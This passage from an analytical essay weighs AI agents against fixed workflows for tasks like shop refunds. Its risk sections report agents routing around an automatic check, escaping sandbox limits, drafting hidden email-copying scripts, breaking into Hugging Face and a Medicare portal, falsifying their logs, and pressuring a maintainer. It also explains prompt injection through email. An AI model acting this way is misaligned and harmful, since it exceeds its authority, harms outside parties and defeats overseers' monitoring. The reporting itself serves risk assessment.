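4. It checks its output, and if the check fails, it returns to the diagnosis or the choice of response.

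They then compare two sets of inputs. R(model) contains everything that the model could handle well after any practical adjustment, such as further training. R(tools) contains everything that some sequence of outside resources could handle, with or without the model's help. An agentic system can in principle reach both:

R(agent) = R(model) ∪ R(tools)

This combined set can't be smaller than R(model), and it is larger whenever the tools supply something the model lacks, such as yesterday's news or the exact product of two 20-digit numbers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition is "tautological by design" and say its value depends on which resources the system has.

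The proposition is correct, but it compares agents with retrained models, not with fixed workflows. A workflow can also search the web, call a calculator or pass a case to a person. The refund mailbox already uses an outside resource when it looks up an order. Wang and colleagues' four conditions don't require a language model to choose the next step. Code could run the diagnosis, select a response from a list and start again after a failed check, so a workflow with the right branches would count as agentic by their definition.

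A second difficulty is that R(tools) includes every input for which a successful sequence of actions exists, whether or not the agent would find it. Given an unfamiliar email, the agent must notice the problem, choose a suitable response and carry it out correctly. If it managed each step 80% of the time, and the three were independent, it would succeed in about half of such cases (0.8³ = 0.51). The studies of retrieval and software repair give some idea of how often each step fails.

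On FEVER, the agent often failed to notice when a claim needed checking. It had a search tool but didn't use it for about half the claims it should have checked.

Agents also had more trouble changing method than the argument implies. The retrieval agent rarely searched again, and when it did, about half of what it found was the same as before. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent repairing a bug in Django, a tool for building websites. They ran it five times, and each time it confidently edited the same wrong file. When they told it where to look, it wrote a correct fix.

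Checking can fail too, even in software, where checks are unusually easy to run. When Xia and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write tests for the 300 problems, it produced 213 that reproduced the reported fault, but only 94 of those passed once the official fix was applied. A system that relied on these tests alone would have rejected the right answer more than half the time, which is why Agentless falls back on the project's own tests when no fix passes the new one. The tests failed partly because some bug reports lacked the information needed to write a proper test. Newer models may well write better tests, but they would still lack that information.

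Wang and colleagues have a stronger argument about combinations of complications. Suppose a customer who paid partly with a gift card and has since moved abroad wants to return one of two lamps. The designers of the shop's workflow may have planned for each complication separately without writing a path for all three together. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of complications, so they can't write a path for every one. An agent with access to orders, gift cards and shipping rates could work out the steps for this customer as it went along. A workflow can do the same only if its designers built steps that combine freely, and something would still have to decide their order.

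This is a real structural advantage for agents, but Wang and colleagues don't measure its size. As evidence, they cite existing techniques that tend to help most on difficult inputs, such as having a model check its answer against several others. They call these partial examples of what they have in mind, and say that agents should complement better training, not replace it.

### Faults, renamed fields and rephrased requests

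Rabanser and colleagues tested what happens to agents when conditions change, using 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web research and work with files. The other set has 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds under the airline's rules. The full airline set has 50 tasks, but the study left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

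For each kind of disturbance, the researchers divided an agent's accuracy under the disturbance by its normal accuracy and capped the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy fell from 80% to 72% would score 0.9. An agent that was usually wrong would score 1 if it was wrong just as often under the disturbance.

The test with random tool failures, which most models handled well, was milder than its 20% failure rate suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the fault-injection software also retried each failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so only 2.1% of all calls ended in a fault that reached the agent. About 19% of ten-call tasks would include at least one such fault. Ordinary retry code resolved the other faults before they reached the agent, and a fixed workflow could use the same code.

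The test of altered tools is closer to the problems RPA has had. Rabanser and colleagues changed field names such as "flight_number" to "flightNumber", rewrote 14:00 as 2:00 PM, and wrapped the tools' replies in an extra layer of data. Most models again lost little accuracy. Changes like these can stop a script, as when the supplier renamed "Amount due" to "Balance". Agents therefore appear to cope with one common cause of failure in rigid automation.

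The study didn't include a fixed workflow for comparison, so it is unclear how much the agent loop contributed. A fixed workflow that used a language model to extract data could also recognize that 2:00 PM and 14:00 are the same time. It would have trouble with the renamed field if program code had to find it. The difference may therefore depend mainly on whether a model or code reads the data, and less on what chooses the next step.

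The alterations were also designed to be harmless. Each preserved the meaning of the data, and when an agent used a renamed field in a request, the test software translated it back before running the tool. None resembled the added discount box that made the payment script pay $40 instead of $960. Rabanser and colleagues say that their tests don't yet cover reorganized databases, new versions of a tool or shifting document layouts. A score near 1 on renamed fields isn't evidence that an agent would notice that $40 is an odd total for a $960 order, though it might.

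The rephrased requests imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but the accuracy of several models dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading usually still leads to the right one. On the open web, the same misreading can start a different search, and the error grows from there.

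They didn't test this explanation separately, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. If the explanation is right, it supports part of the case for fixed workflows, because restricting what a system can do also limits how far it can go wrong when it misunderstands something.

Repeated runs of the same task also varied more than users might expect. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their outcomes were often inconsistent. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. On the harder GAIA tasks, the Gemini models and many of the Claude models took many more actions, so their costs were hard to predict as well. Schulz and colleagues saw the same kind of variation when their agent missed five reports one week and none the next.

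### Knowing when an answer is wrong

An agent that can't handle an unusual email could still improve on the refund mailbox by reporting that it was unsure. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues gave the agent a record of its work and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it had succeeded.

Newer models, especially Claude models, are better calibrated than older ones, though all the models were still overconfident on the airline tasks. But even good calibration may not help a shop find which refunds were wrong, as the mailbox's log illustrated.

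The researchers therefore tested whether accuracy would rise if people set aside the tasks in which an agent was least confident. On the airline tasks, this worked no better for most models than setting aside tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models had some ability to identify their failures, but a few of the most recent were worse at it than earlier ones. The airline results are rough because there were only 26 tasks, but they are still discouraging because those tasks are the most like the refund mailbox.

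Timing also matters, because the agents gave their ratings after they had finished, when an airline agent had already changed the booking. To prevent a wrong refund, a shop would need to learn of the agent's doubts before paying it. A rating given at that stage might be better or worse than the ones in the study, since the agent would have less of its own work to review.

An agent can also report only what it has noticed. After each patient's search, the medical agent had to return the number of reports it had downloaded and a list of any that were unavailable. A report that wouldn't load could appear on that list, but if the agent overlooked a report in the portal, neither the number nor the list would show the omission. The clinic would find out only by comparing the downloads with its own record of each patient's exams.

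## Where do agent loops add risk?

The comparisons of agents and pipelines measured accuracy, which counts missing a report and paying a stranger as one mistake each. A company choosing a design also needs to know how bad the worst mistake could be, which depends only partly on the agent loop.

### Choosing a step and being able to take it

Developers decide separately who chooses the next step and which steps the system can take. They control the available steps through permissions: the tools they connect, the accounts those tools can use, and limits such as a maximum refund.

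The shop could build an agent that answers employees' questions by searching its policy files. The agent can only read files and write answers. The model chooses every search, so nobody can predict the agent's path, but the worst it can do is give a wrong answer or quote a file that the employee shouldn't see. The refund mailbox follows steps that anyone can read in its code, but it can send the shop's money to the wrong people.

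| | Can only read | Can send payments |
|---|---|---|
| Code chooses the next step | Nightly list of late deliveries: a wrong list | Refund mailbox: wrong refunds, repeated until someone notices |
| Model chooses the next step | Agent that searches policy files: a wrong answer, or a confidential file quoted to the wrong employee | Refund agent: wrong refunds, in combinations that nobody planned |

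The worst case therefore depends on what a system can pay, send or delete, not just on whether it runs in a loop. A company worried about large losses should look at those abilities first.

In practice, choosing an agent loop often means granting broader permissions. Developers can list what a system might do when each tool does one narrow thing, such as refunding an order up to the amount paid, but not when a tool runs any command the model writes, since that covers almost everything the computer can do. Agents often get such tools because they are usually built for work whose steps nobody could list.

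### What a fixed path guarantees

Even when the refund mailbox gets a refund wrong, its developers know it took no action outside their written list. Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* about a hotel-booking workflow, which can't end by deleting someone's files. The guarantee weakens if a step runs code the model has just written, because the allowed actions then include whatever that code does.

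The mailbox workflow also limits the number of steps. It calls the model three times per email, so 10,000 emails a month mean 30,000 calls, and the shop can work out its largest possible bill if it also limits the length of each email and reply. An agent limited to ten rounds per email could make up to 100,000 calls, and it may reach its limit partway through a job, after paying the refund but before writing to the customer.

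The developers can also compare every log with the workflow's design. A complete refund should leave five entries in a known order, so a short program can flag any run with an extra, missing or repeated step. An agent's log has no single correct sequence. A program can check it for forbidden actions, but a person or another model has to judge whether the permitted actions made sense together.

These guarantees don't stop a workflow from taking a permitted action on the wrong case. For example, if the shop introduces a 20% discount code, the order field that the workflow reads may still contain the list price. A customer who paid $48 for a $60 lamp would then get $60 back. Few customers complain about receiving too much, so the workflow could repeat this $12 error on 3,000 refunds and lose $36,000 while every log matched the design. In the far more severe failures of Robodebt and Ariane 5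 flight 501, fixed programs also did only what their code specified.

### Combinations nobody reviewed

The developers of an agent mostly review its tools, because they can't review every sequence of actions it might take. Say the shop lets its refund agent pay up to $100 without a manager's approval. A customer returns a $180 table, and the agent issues two refunds of $90. Each payment is within the limit when checked alone, but no manager has approved the $180 total. The fixed workflow can't split a refund this way unless someone writes a second refund step.

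OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work unattended for long periods tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was solving. When an automatic check blocked one of its actions, the model found a series of steps that the check would let through. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to assess both whether each action is acceptable and where the whole sequence is heading.

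OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built a monitor of that sort and replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on failures it already knew about.

The shop has an easier remedy, since its code can add up all refunds on an order before paying another. But someone has to think of split refunds to write that rule. People write permission rules for the abuses they can foresee, so the agent's developers are in much the same position as the designers of a workflow. The agent may handle an unexpected email and still do harm that its developers didn't think to block.

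### Text that changes the task

A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and nothing reliably stops it from treating a sentence in the material as an instruction. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in emails, web pages or documents, which is called prompt injection. Agent loops increase the danger because the model chooses each action after reading what it has found so far.

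Geambasu and colleagues describe a personal agent asked to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended in a recent email. The agent can search the user's inbox, make bookings and use tools it needs for other jobs. Anyone can send the user an email, and a malicious one that turns up in the search could contain instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger or book a different property.

With a fixed plan, code would find Bob's email, a model would extract the listing and the dates, and code would make the booking. A command in the email to forward the inbox would not change these steps, because the developers set them in advance. The extraction step can return only a listing and dates, and no step forwards mail.

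But the listing still comes from the email. If a different Bob sent it, or someone posing as Bob, the workflow will book the wrong property, even though the email can't change what the workflow does next. In a workflow with branches, false text can also affect which of the written paths the code takes. A customer who falsely claims that a lamp caught fire might reach a branch that pays refunds without asking for the lamp back.

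This protection can also keep a workflow from finishing a task. If Bob's email only links to a document that contains the real details, a plan made before anyone read the email may have no step for opening the document, while an agent could open it and continue. Geambasu and colleagues favor workflows that engineers have tested thoroughly and many people can reuse, but they argue from worked examples and don't measure how often each design fails.

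Even text that wasn't written by an attacker can redirect an agent. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The experiment's public instructions were to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the public instructions and spent an hour finding a way past restrictions that should have kept it off the site. Earlier models had stopped when they reached those restrictions.

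### Errors that build up over a long run

An early mistake can spoil the rest of an agent's run, as Xia and colleagues argued about software repair. An agent that looks up the wrong order may find that nothing matches and start investigating a problem that doesn't exist. The refund mailbox could make the same mistake, but it would still stop after five steps.

Long runs add another difficulty because the agent works from a growing record of instructions, actions and results. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, though targeted training helped. When the record becomes too long, the software may replace the older part with a summary. The agent then relies on that summary, even if it contains errors or omits something.

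*OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock, 2026) describes an example that OpenAI disclosed on November 18, 2026. A research model in training had to write a document about health and fitness priorities. After the software condensed the model's record, the model looked for a file about vehicle costs, which the user had never mentioned. It then wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized address, but it never ran them, and no email went out.

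The timing suggests that the agent lost track of its task. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects that the behavior came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection, but says it is uncertain.

The shop can avoid much of this risk by starting a new run for every email. If its agent handles a whole day's email in one run, an early error about the returns policy, such as that the shop now accepts late returns, could affect every refund for the rest of the day. The fixed workflow starts fresh with each email unless its developers have set it to carry information over.

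### Going beyond what anyone authorized

In their work on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues distinguish loop failures from unauthorized conduct. An agent that repeats a failed search 500 times has a faulty stopping rule. If it instead responds by logging in with an employee's password, it exceeds its authority, even if it then finds the right order. Both failures can occur in the same run.

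The largest known case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

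OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents took control of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

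The agents were trying to pass their test, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, since it might reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

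Some agents refused to join, but others reversed their decisions after reading messages from the group. One had stopped because it recognized that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this message, which no outside attacker had planted, as authorization.

The agents also falsified some entries in the record of what they had done, always on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A company that relies on an agent's log therefore has to keep that log where the agent can't alter it.

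METR's access was limited. OpenAI chose the period METR investigated and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that nothing important was removed without a note. METR also had so much material that it delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behavior in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

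In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the activity and has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some of the attempts nearly succeeded.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. In some runs, a setup mistake had left the agent with no apparent permitted solution. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake explains only part of the behavior.

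Fixed workflows can also receive impossible tasks. If the refund mailbox gets a request about an order that doesn't exist, the lookup fails and the run stops or continues with bad data. Either result may be wrong, but the workflow can only run steps that someone wrote.

### From test agents to a refund agent

All these agents worked under conditions that a shop is unlikely to reproduce. They had open-ended tools and a task that required them to attack something, and the testers had switched off many of the usual safeguards. Most of the activity in the July attack came from an internal research model, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

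OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model would break into infrastructure, and found that the instructions and software it uses as safeguards in ChatGPT could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. But a shop can't work out how often to expect trouble without knowing the starting rate. A hundredfold reduction would turn 10% into 1 in 1,000, or 0.1% into 1 in 100,000.

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It identified "recklessness", a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm, but judged such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the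 time.

Both companies sell these models and have an interest in reassuring customers. There is also some evidence that an agent can break into a system even when its task doesn't involve hacking. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in June 2026 broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. After reviewing past runs, OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, and it notified the agency on September 10. This agent also lacked the usual safeguards.

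Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* that Anthropic disclosed three further cases in October. Its agents had sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and used a flaw in a state website to avoid paying for data. The form case matters more to an ordinary company than its modest scale suggests, because submitting a form is much closer to office work than attacking a server is.

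A refund agent that can only look up an order, refund up to the amount paid and write to the customer has no obvious route to another company's servers. It could still misuse its permissions. If a customer insists on a refund for an order that doesn't exist, the agent might refund one of her real orders to close the request.

Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its access as if it were untrusted. In this approach, separate software enforces limits that the agent can't waive. An instruction forbidding large refunds doesn't meet that standard, because the same model has to interpret the instruction and decide whether to follow it.

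Companies can't easily apply public incidents to their own agents because the disclosures usually omit details of the setup. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a collection of 59 incidents compiled by Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. A company can learn from the rest what kinds of failure are possible, but not how closely the agents resembled its own.

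### When one severe action outweighs many small errors

With the invented figures from the coverage formula, the agent makes 23 fewer errors per 1,000 emails than the workflow at 90% coverage. Suppose an ordinary error costs $50 to fix and a severe action, such as sending customers' details to a stranger, costs $5,000. Making 23 fewer errors then saves $1,150 per 1,000 emails, or $1.15 per email, so one severe action cancels the savings from about 4,300 emails ($5,000 ÷ $1.15). If the agent takes more than one severe action per 4,300 emails and the workflow never takes any, the workflow is cheaper despite making more mistakes.

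In general, the agent keeps its advantage only while

*s* < *g* / *k*

where *s* is the rate of severe actions, *g* is the reduction in the ordinary error rate (0.023 here), and *k* is the cost of a severe action divided by that of an ordinary error. If a sample contains no severe actions, it has to include about 3/*s* cases to give 95% confidence that the true rate is below *s*.

| Cost of a severe action, in ordinary errors | Agent loses its advantage above | Test cases needed, with no severe action |
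|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 430 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 1 in 4,300 | 13,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 130,000 |

If the workflow can also take severe actions, the agent's added risk is only the difference between their rates of severe actions. With a workflow rate of 1 in 10,000 cases and a cost ratio of 100, the agent's rate could reach about 1 in 3,000 before it lost its advantage. At 98% coverage, the calculation is unnecessary because the agent already makes more errors than the workflow.

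An average cost also leaves out the timing and size of individual losses. A fault in a fixed workflow may do no harm for years and then affect thousands of cases in a week. Some losses could close the shop, so the owner might reasonably reject a small chance of one even if the agent cost less on average.

Rates from the 2026 incidents may not be comparable with the 1 in 4,300 threshold, and they fall on both sides of it. AISI's 10 runs in 122 are about 1 in 12, far above the threshold. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, well below it. Anthropic later found a seventh affected run and extended its search to about 481 million transcripts, which lowers the rate to about 1 in 69 million.

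These figures differ by a factor of millions mainly because they count different things. AISI counted runs of one difficult exercise with open internet access and included failed attempts. Anthropic's largest total covers all sorts of training and testing, and it searched for incidents at least as severe as the four it already knew about. None of these rates describes an agent handling refunds, so the shop would have to measure its own rate.

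Measuring a rate near 1 in 4,300 would take about 13,000 test cases, and someone would have to check each one for harm beyond the refund. The shop can reduce the number of cases needed by restricting what the agent can do. If separate software limits the damage from any one action to ten times the cost of an ordinary error, the agent can take ten times as many severe actions before losing its advantage, so 1,300 cases would be enough.

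## Can a fixed workflow be made to notice inputs it was not built for?

Tighter permissions limit the damage an agent's mistakes can do, but they don't stop the refund mailbox workflow from paying half of what it owes. To prevent that, the workflow needs a check that separates unusual emails from ordinary ones, and escalation, which means handing a case to a person or another system instead of finishing it.

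Older automation could do this to some extent. According to *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on handling errors in agent systems, expert systems responded to predefined conditions by applying a default rule or asking the user. But someone had to foresee each condition, and MYCIN had none that covered the cholera patient. A workflow needs checks that also work on emails nobody described in advance.

### Six checks for the refund mailbox

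Few public n8n templates check a model's output with any rigor, although developers have at least six methods to choose from.

| Check | An email it could catch | An email it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| An "other" category | A job application | A refund request for two orders, which fits "refund request" |
| Format and range rules | A request with no order number, if the model leaves the field blank | A request for two orders, if the recorded number is valid |
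| Comparison with source records | A $60 refund on a lamp that cost $48 after a discount | A request whose second order the workflow never looked up |
| A second model as reviewer | A request for two orders, if the reviewer has to list every order in the email | A lamp that caught fire, if the reviewer checks only the refund |
| A confidence threshold | A vague email that could be a refund request or a delivery question | A request for two orders that the model classifies with high confidence |
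| Sampling of finished cases | Any fault that recurs often enough to appear in the sample | A rare fault |

The email about orders 1041 and 1058 gets past four of the six. The developers could write code that counts the four-digit numbers in each email and stops the run if it finds more than one. This would catch the second order, but it would also stop the run on some harmless emails that mention a year. The developers would also have to anticipate that an email might mention a second order, and if they did, they could design the extraction step to record a list instead.

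Format rules are easy to apply but often miss the errors that matter. *Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a software-repair agent from Fujitsu that failed on 126 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. None of the failures came from an empty or malformed fix. In 91.3% of them, the fix applied cleanly to the project's code but didn't solve the problem.

Checking a workflow's output against a record can catch an error only if the record comes from a source the workflow didn't use. For example, comparing the workflow's price with the customer's card payment can reveal a discount error because the workflow took its price from a different field.

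Sampling finished cases can't stop a wrong refund, since the shop has already paid it, but nobody has to guess what kind of fault to look for. If 2% of finished cases contain the same fault, an employee who reads 50 random cases has a 64% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, she would have to read 149.

### How often models recognize what doesn't fit

The simplest defense is to give the model a way to reject an input. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested this on scanned pages that models had to sort into 16 categories such as letter, invoice and résumé. They added "none of the above" as a seventeenth option and included documents that belonged to no category. Four models rejected between 3.1% and 64.2% of these documents, so even the best one put more than a third of them in a category they didn't fit. Larson and Leach instructed the models not to choose the new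 option merely because they were unsure which of two categories applied. Without that instruction, the models might have rejected more of these documents, but they would probably also have rejected more pages that did fit a category.

Better descriptions of the categories may not help. When Larson and Leach wrote definitions that matched how people had labeled this collection, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose by six percentage points. On documents from other sources, the same definitions made no clear difference to that model and increased Qwen 3 32B's errors by 26%. Using fewer categories seems more promising. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), every language model got better at detecting out-of-scope requests when it had fewer categories to choose from.

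With a confidence threshold, the workflow escalates an email if the highest probability the model assigns to any category is below, say, 80%. Choosing the threshold is difficult. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set it to catch 95% of out-of-scope requests, then counted how many ordinary requests it also rejected. On two sets of customer requests, it rejected 41% and 50% of the ordinary ones. On a third set, where the ordinary and out-of-scope requests were all about banking, it rejected 97% of the ordinary ones.

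Li and colleagues did much better by reading the model's internal values partway through its processing, before it produced an answer. A small classifier turns those values into a score, and the threshold comes from the scores of *M* ordinary requests. If the developers accept a false-alarm rate of ε, the true probability of rejecting an ordinary request is at most

ε + 1/(*M* + 1)

With 500 ordinary emails and a target of 3%, the limit is 3.2%. In the test where 95% of out-of-scope requests were caught, this method rejected none of the ordinary requests in the two easier sets and 18% of those in the banking set.

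The guarantee holds only while ordinary mail resembles the 500 emails, and it doesn't cover how many unforeseen emails the check will catch. The classifier has to learn from examples of out-of-scope requests, which may not resemble the ones that arrive later. A shop that rents its model usually can't read the model's internal values. The main comparison used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, so newer models might give different results.

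The most realistic figures come from a commercial assistant that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) labeled 6,492 real messages to this assistant. A small classifier narrows 42 request types to three, and a language model either picks one or marks the message as out of scope. When the language model checked every message, it caught 40% of the out-of-scope ones.

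Further training raised this to 70%. The researchers made the training examples by pairing ordinary messages with three wrong request types, so that the right response was to reject all three. This method is attractive because nobody has to imagine the unforeseen messages. But only 51% of the messages the trained model flagged were out of scope.

Catching more out-of-scope requests can mean sorting fewer ordinary ones correctly. On messages to an online gaming company, an earlier method caught 95% of the out-of-scope requests but sorted only 41% of the ordinary ones correctly. Zaera and colleagues' method caught 75% and sorted 56% correctly.

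### What a second model can review

A reviewer model can compare the whole email with the proposed refund, which none of the narrower checks does. But models tend to accept material that looks relevant. *MisleadQA* (2026) asked models whether a passage applied to a question. They were right 96% to 100% of the time when it did, but only 62% of the time when it didn't, even though the passage stated what it covered. A reviewer with the same weakness might wrongly approve a refund based on the returns policy for business customers.

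The reviewer's instructions also matter. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gave an agent ten questions outside its scope, such as a request to design a kind of material it couldn't handle. The agent seldom recognized the problem, yet the reviewer model consistently judged its answers clear and relevant. If a shop asks its reviewer only whether a reply is clear and polite, half-refunds will also get high scores.

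It also helps if the reviewer hasn't taken part in the original work. The Fujitsu agent tried each problem eight times and wrote its own tests on each attempt. Bahrami and colleagues found that it solved 346 problems when each attempt's own tests were used to choose the final fix, 362 when a simple rule based on the size of the fix was used instead of tests, and 376 when each attempt's tests were applied to the other attempts' fixes. All the attempts used the same model, so a fresh run of a model can judge an answer better than the run that produced it.

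### Escalating 107 emails in 1,000

Suppose the developers anticipated 90% of the emails the shop receives, and the workflow is right on 99% of those and 10% of the rest. Without a check, it makes 99 errors per 1,000 emails, 9 on the 900 anticipated ones and 90 on the 100 unforeseen ones. The developers then add a check that catches 80% of unforeseen emails and wrongly flags 3% of anticipated ones.

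| | Emails | Escalated | Finished by the workflow | Errors among those finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | 900 | 27 | 873 | About 9 |
| Unforeseen | 100 | 80 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 107 | 893 | About 27 |

Undetected errors fall from 99 to about 27. This assumes that, within each group, the check is equally likely to flag emails the workflow would answer correctly and emails it would get wrong. In practice, the check might flag oddly worded emails that a language model can handle and miss plainly worded emails about two orders that the workflow would get wrong.

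With these figures, the assumption has a limited effect. If the check caught 80 unforeseen emails, between 10 and 29 errors would remain, depending on how many of the errors it flagged. The 80% is more doubtful. If a shop measured it on strange emails invented by its own staff, the check might catch only 40% of real unforeseen emails, and about 63 errors would get through. A check with the recall and precision that Zaera and colleagues measured would escalate about 137 emails and leave about 36 errors.

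Reviewers have to handle the escalated emails. At four minutes each, the 107 emails take about seven hours, compared with 67 hours for all 1,000. If reviewers get 5% of the 107 wrong, that adds about five errors.

Reviewers would also see many false alarms. The workflow would have answered about 35 of the 107 emails correctly. If coverage improved to 98%, the check would escalate only 45 emails, but 29 of those would be ordinary. A reviewer who finds nothing unusual in most of them may stop reading closely. The flight-planning experiments are also a reason to show her the email before any draft reply.

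A rise in the escalation rate can show staff that the inputs have changed. In the earlier example, a two-for-one offer reduced coverage from 98% to 90% without any change to the code. If the check caught 80% of the new emails, escalations would rise from 45 to 107 per 1,000, and the staff would notice within days.

### Sending exceptions to an agent

A shop that can't spare seven hours might use an agent for the escalated emails. One design combines the two systems like this:

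1. The workflow classifies the email, extracts the order number and runs its checks.
2. If every check passes, the workflow applies the refund rule and replies.
3. If a check fails, code sends the original email to an agent that can look up orders, payments and deliveries but can't pay anyone.
4. The agent proposes a refund and lists the records that support it.
5. An employee approves, changes or rejects the proposal.

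Suppose the shop drops the last step and has code pay whatever the agent proposes. If the agent is right on 60% of unforeseen emails and 96% of ordinary ones, as in the coverage example, it makes about 33 errors on the 107 escalated emails. Adding the 27 errors that pass the check brings the total to 60. With these invented figures, the combination does better than the workflow alone, which makes 99 errors, or the agent alone, which makes 76. Keeping the employee would reduce the errors further.

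### Putting fixed tools inside an agent

In another design, the agent handles every email, but developers put the critical operations into fixed code:

1. The agent reads the email and decides which orders to look up.
2. To pay a refund, it has to call a refund tool, because it has no other access to money.
3. Code inside the tool checks the 30-day rule, adds up earlier refunds on the order, and refuses any total above the amount paid.
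4. The tool pays or refuses, and the agent writes to the customer.

The agent that fetched mammography reports already worked partly in this way, since code filtered and saved the files. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *XFlow*, measured the effect of such controls on simulated customer-service tasks. They ran an ordinary agent with and without gates that could block an action until it met a condition. For each run, they recorded whether the agent completed the task and whether it followed the company's rules along the way. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

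| Type of company | Task completed, without and with gates | Rules followed, without and with gates | Both, without and with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 87.6%, 85.8% | 95.6%, 99.1% | 83.7%, 85.0% |
| Airline | 81.6%, 85.7% | 87.8%, 93.9% | 71.6%, 80.4% |
| Telecom | 99.1%, 100% | 63.7%, 100% | 63.1%, 100% |

The telecom agent almost always reached the right result, but in more than a third of runs it broke a rule on the way. An airline example shows how this can happen. A customer wanted to change a passenger's name, and the agent asked whether the date of birth was still correct. The customer said yes, and the agent changed the booking without getting explicit permission. With the gate, the agent had to ask for that permission first.

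The gates improved rule-following in all three cases, but task completion changed little and fell slightly in retail. The gates enforced the benchmark's written policies, so their designers knew the rules in advance. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, rule-following in telecom rose only from 77.2% to 82.5%. In the refund shop, a fixed tool couldn't make the agent refund an order the agent had overlooked.

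### Having an agent write the workflow

An agent can also help before the workflow runs. Suppose the shop collects 40 escalated emails about multiple orders:

1. An agent studies some of the emails and drafts code for a new branch.
2. Developers run the new version on old emails with known answers, including some about multiple orders that the agent hasn't seen.
3. A person reviews the code and releases it.
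4. The workflow handles later emails of this kind without the agent.

An agent's strange output then becomes a line of code that someone can reject before it affects a customer. But the first 40 customers still need another solution, and the tests cover only the problems somebody anticipated. If the agent writes both the branch and the tests, it may repeat the same error in each, so the Fujitsu result is a reason to get the tests from another source.

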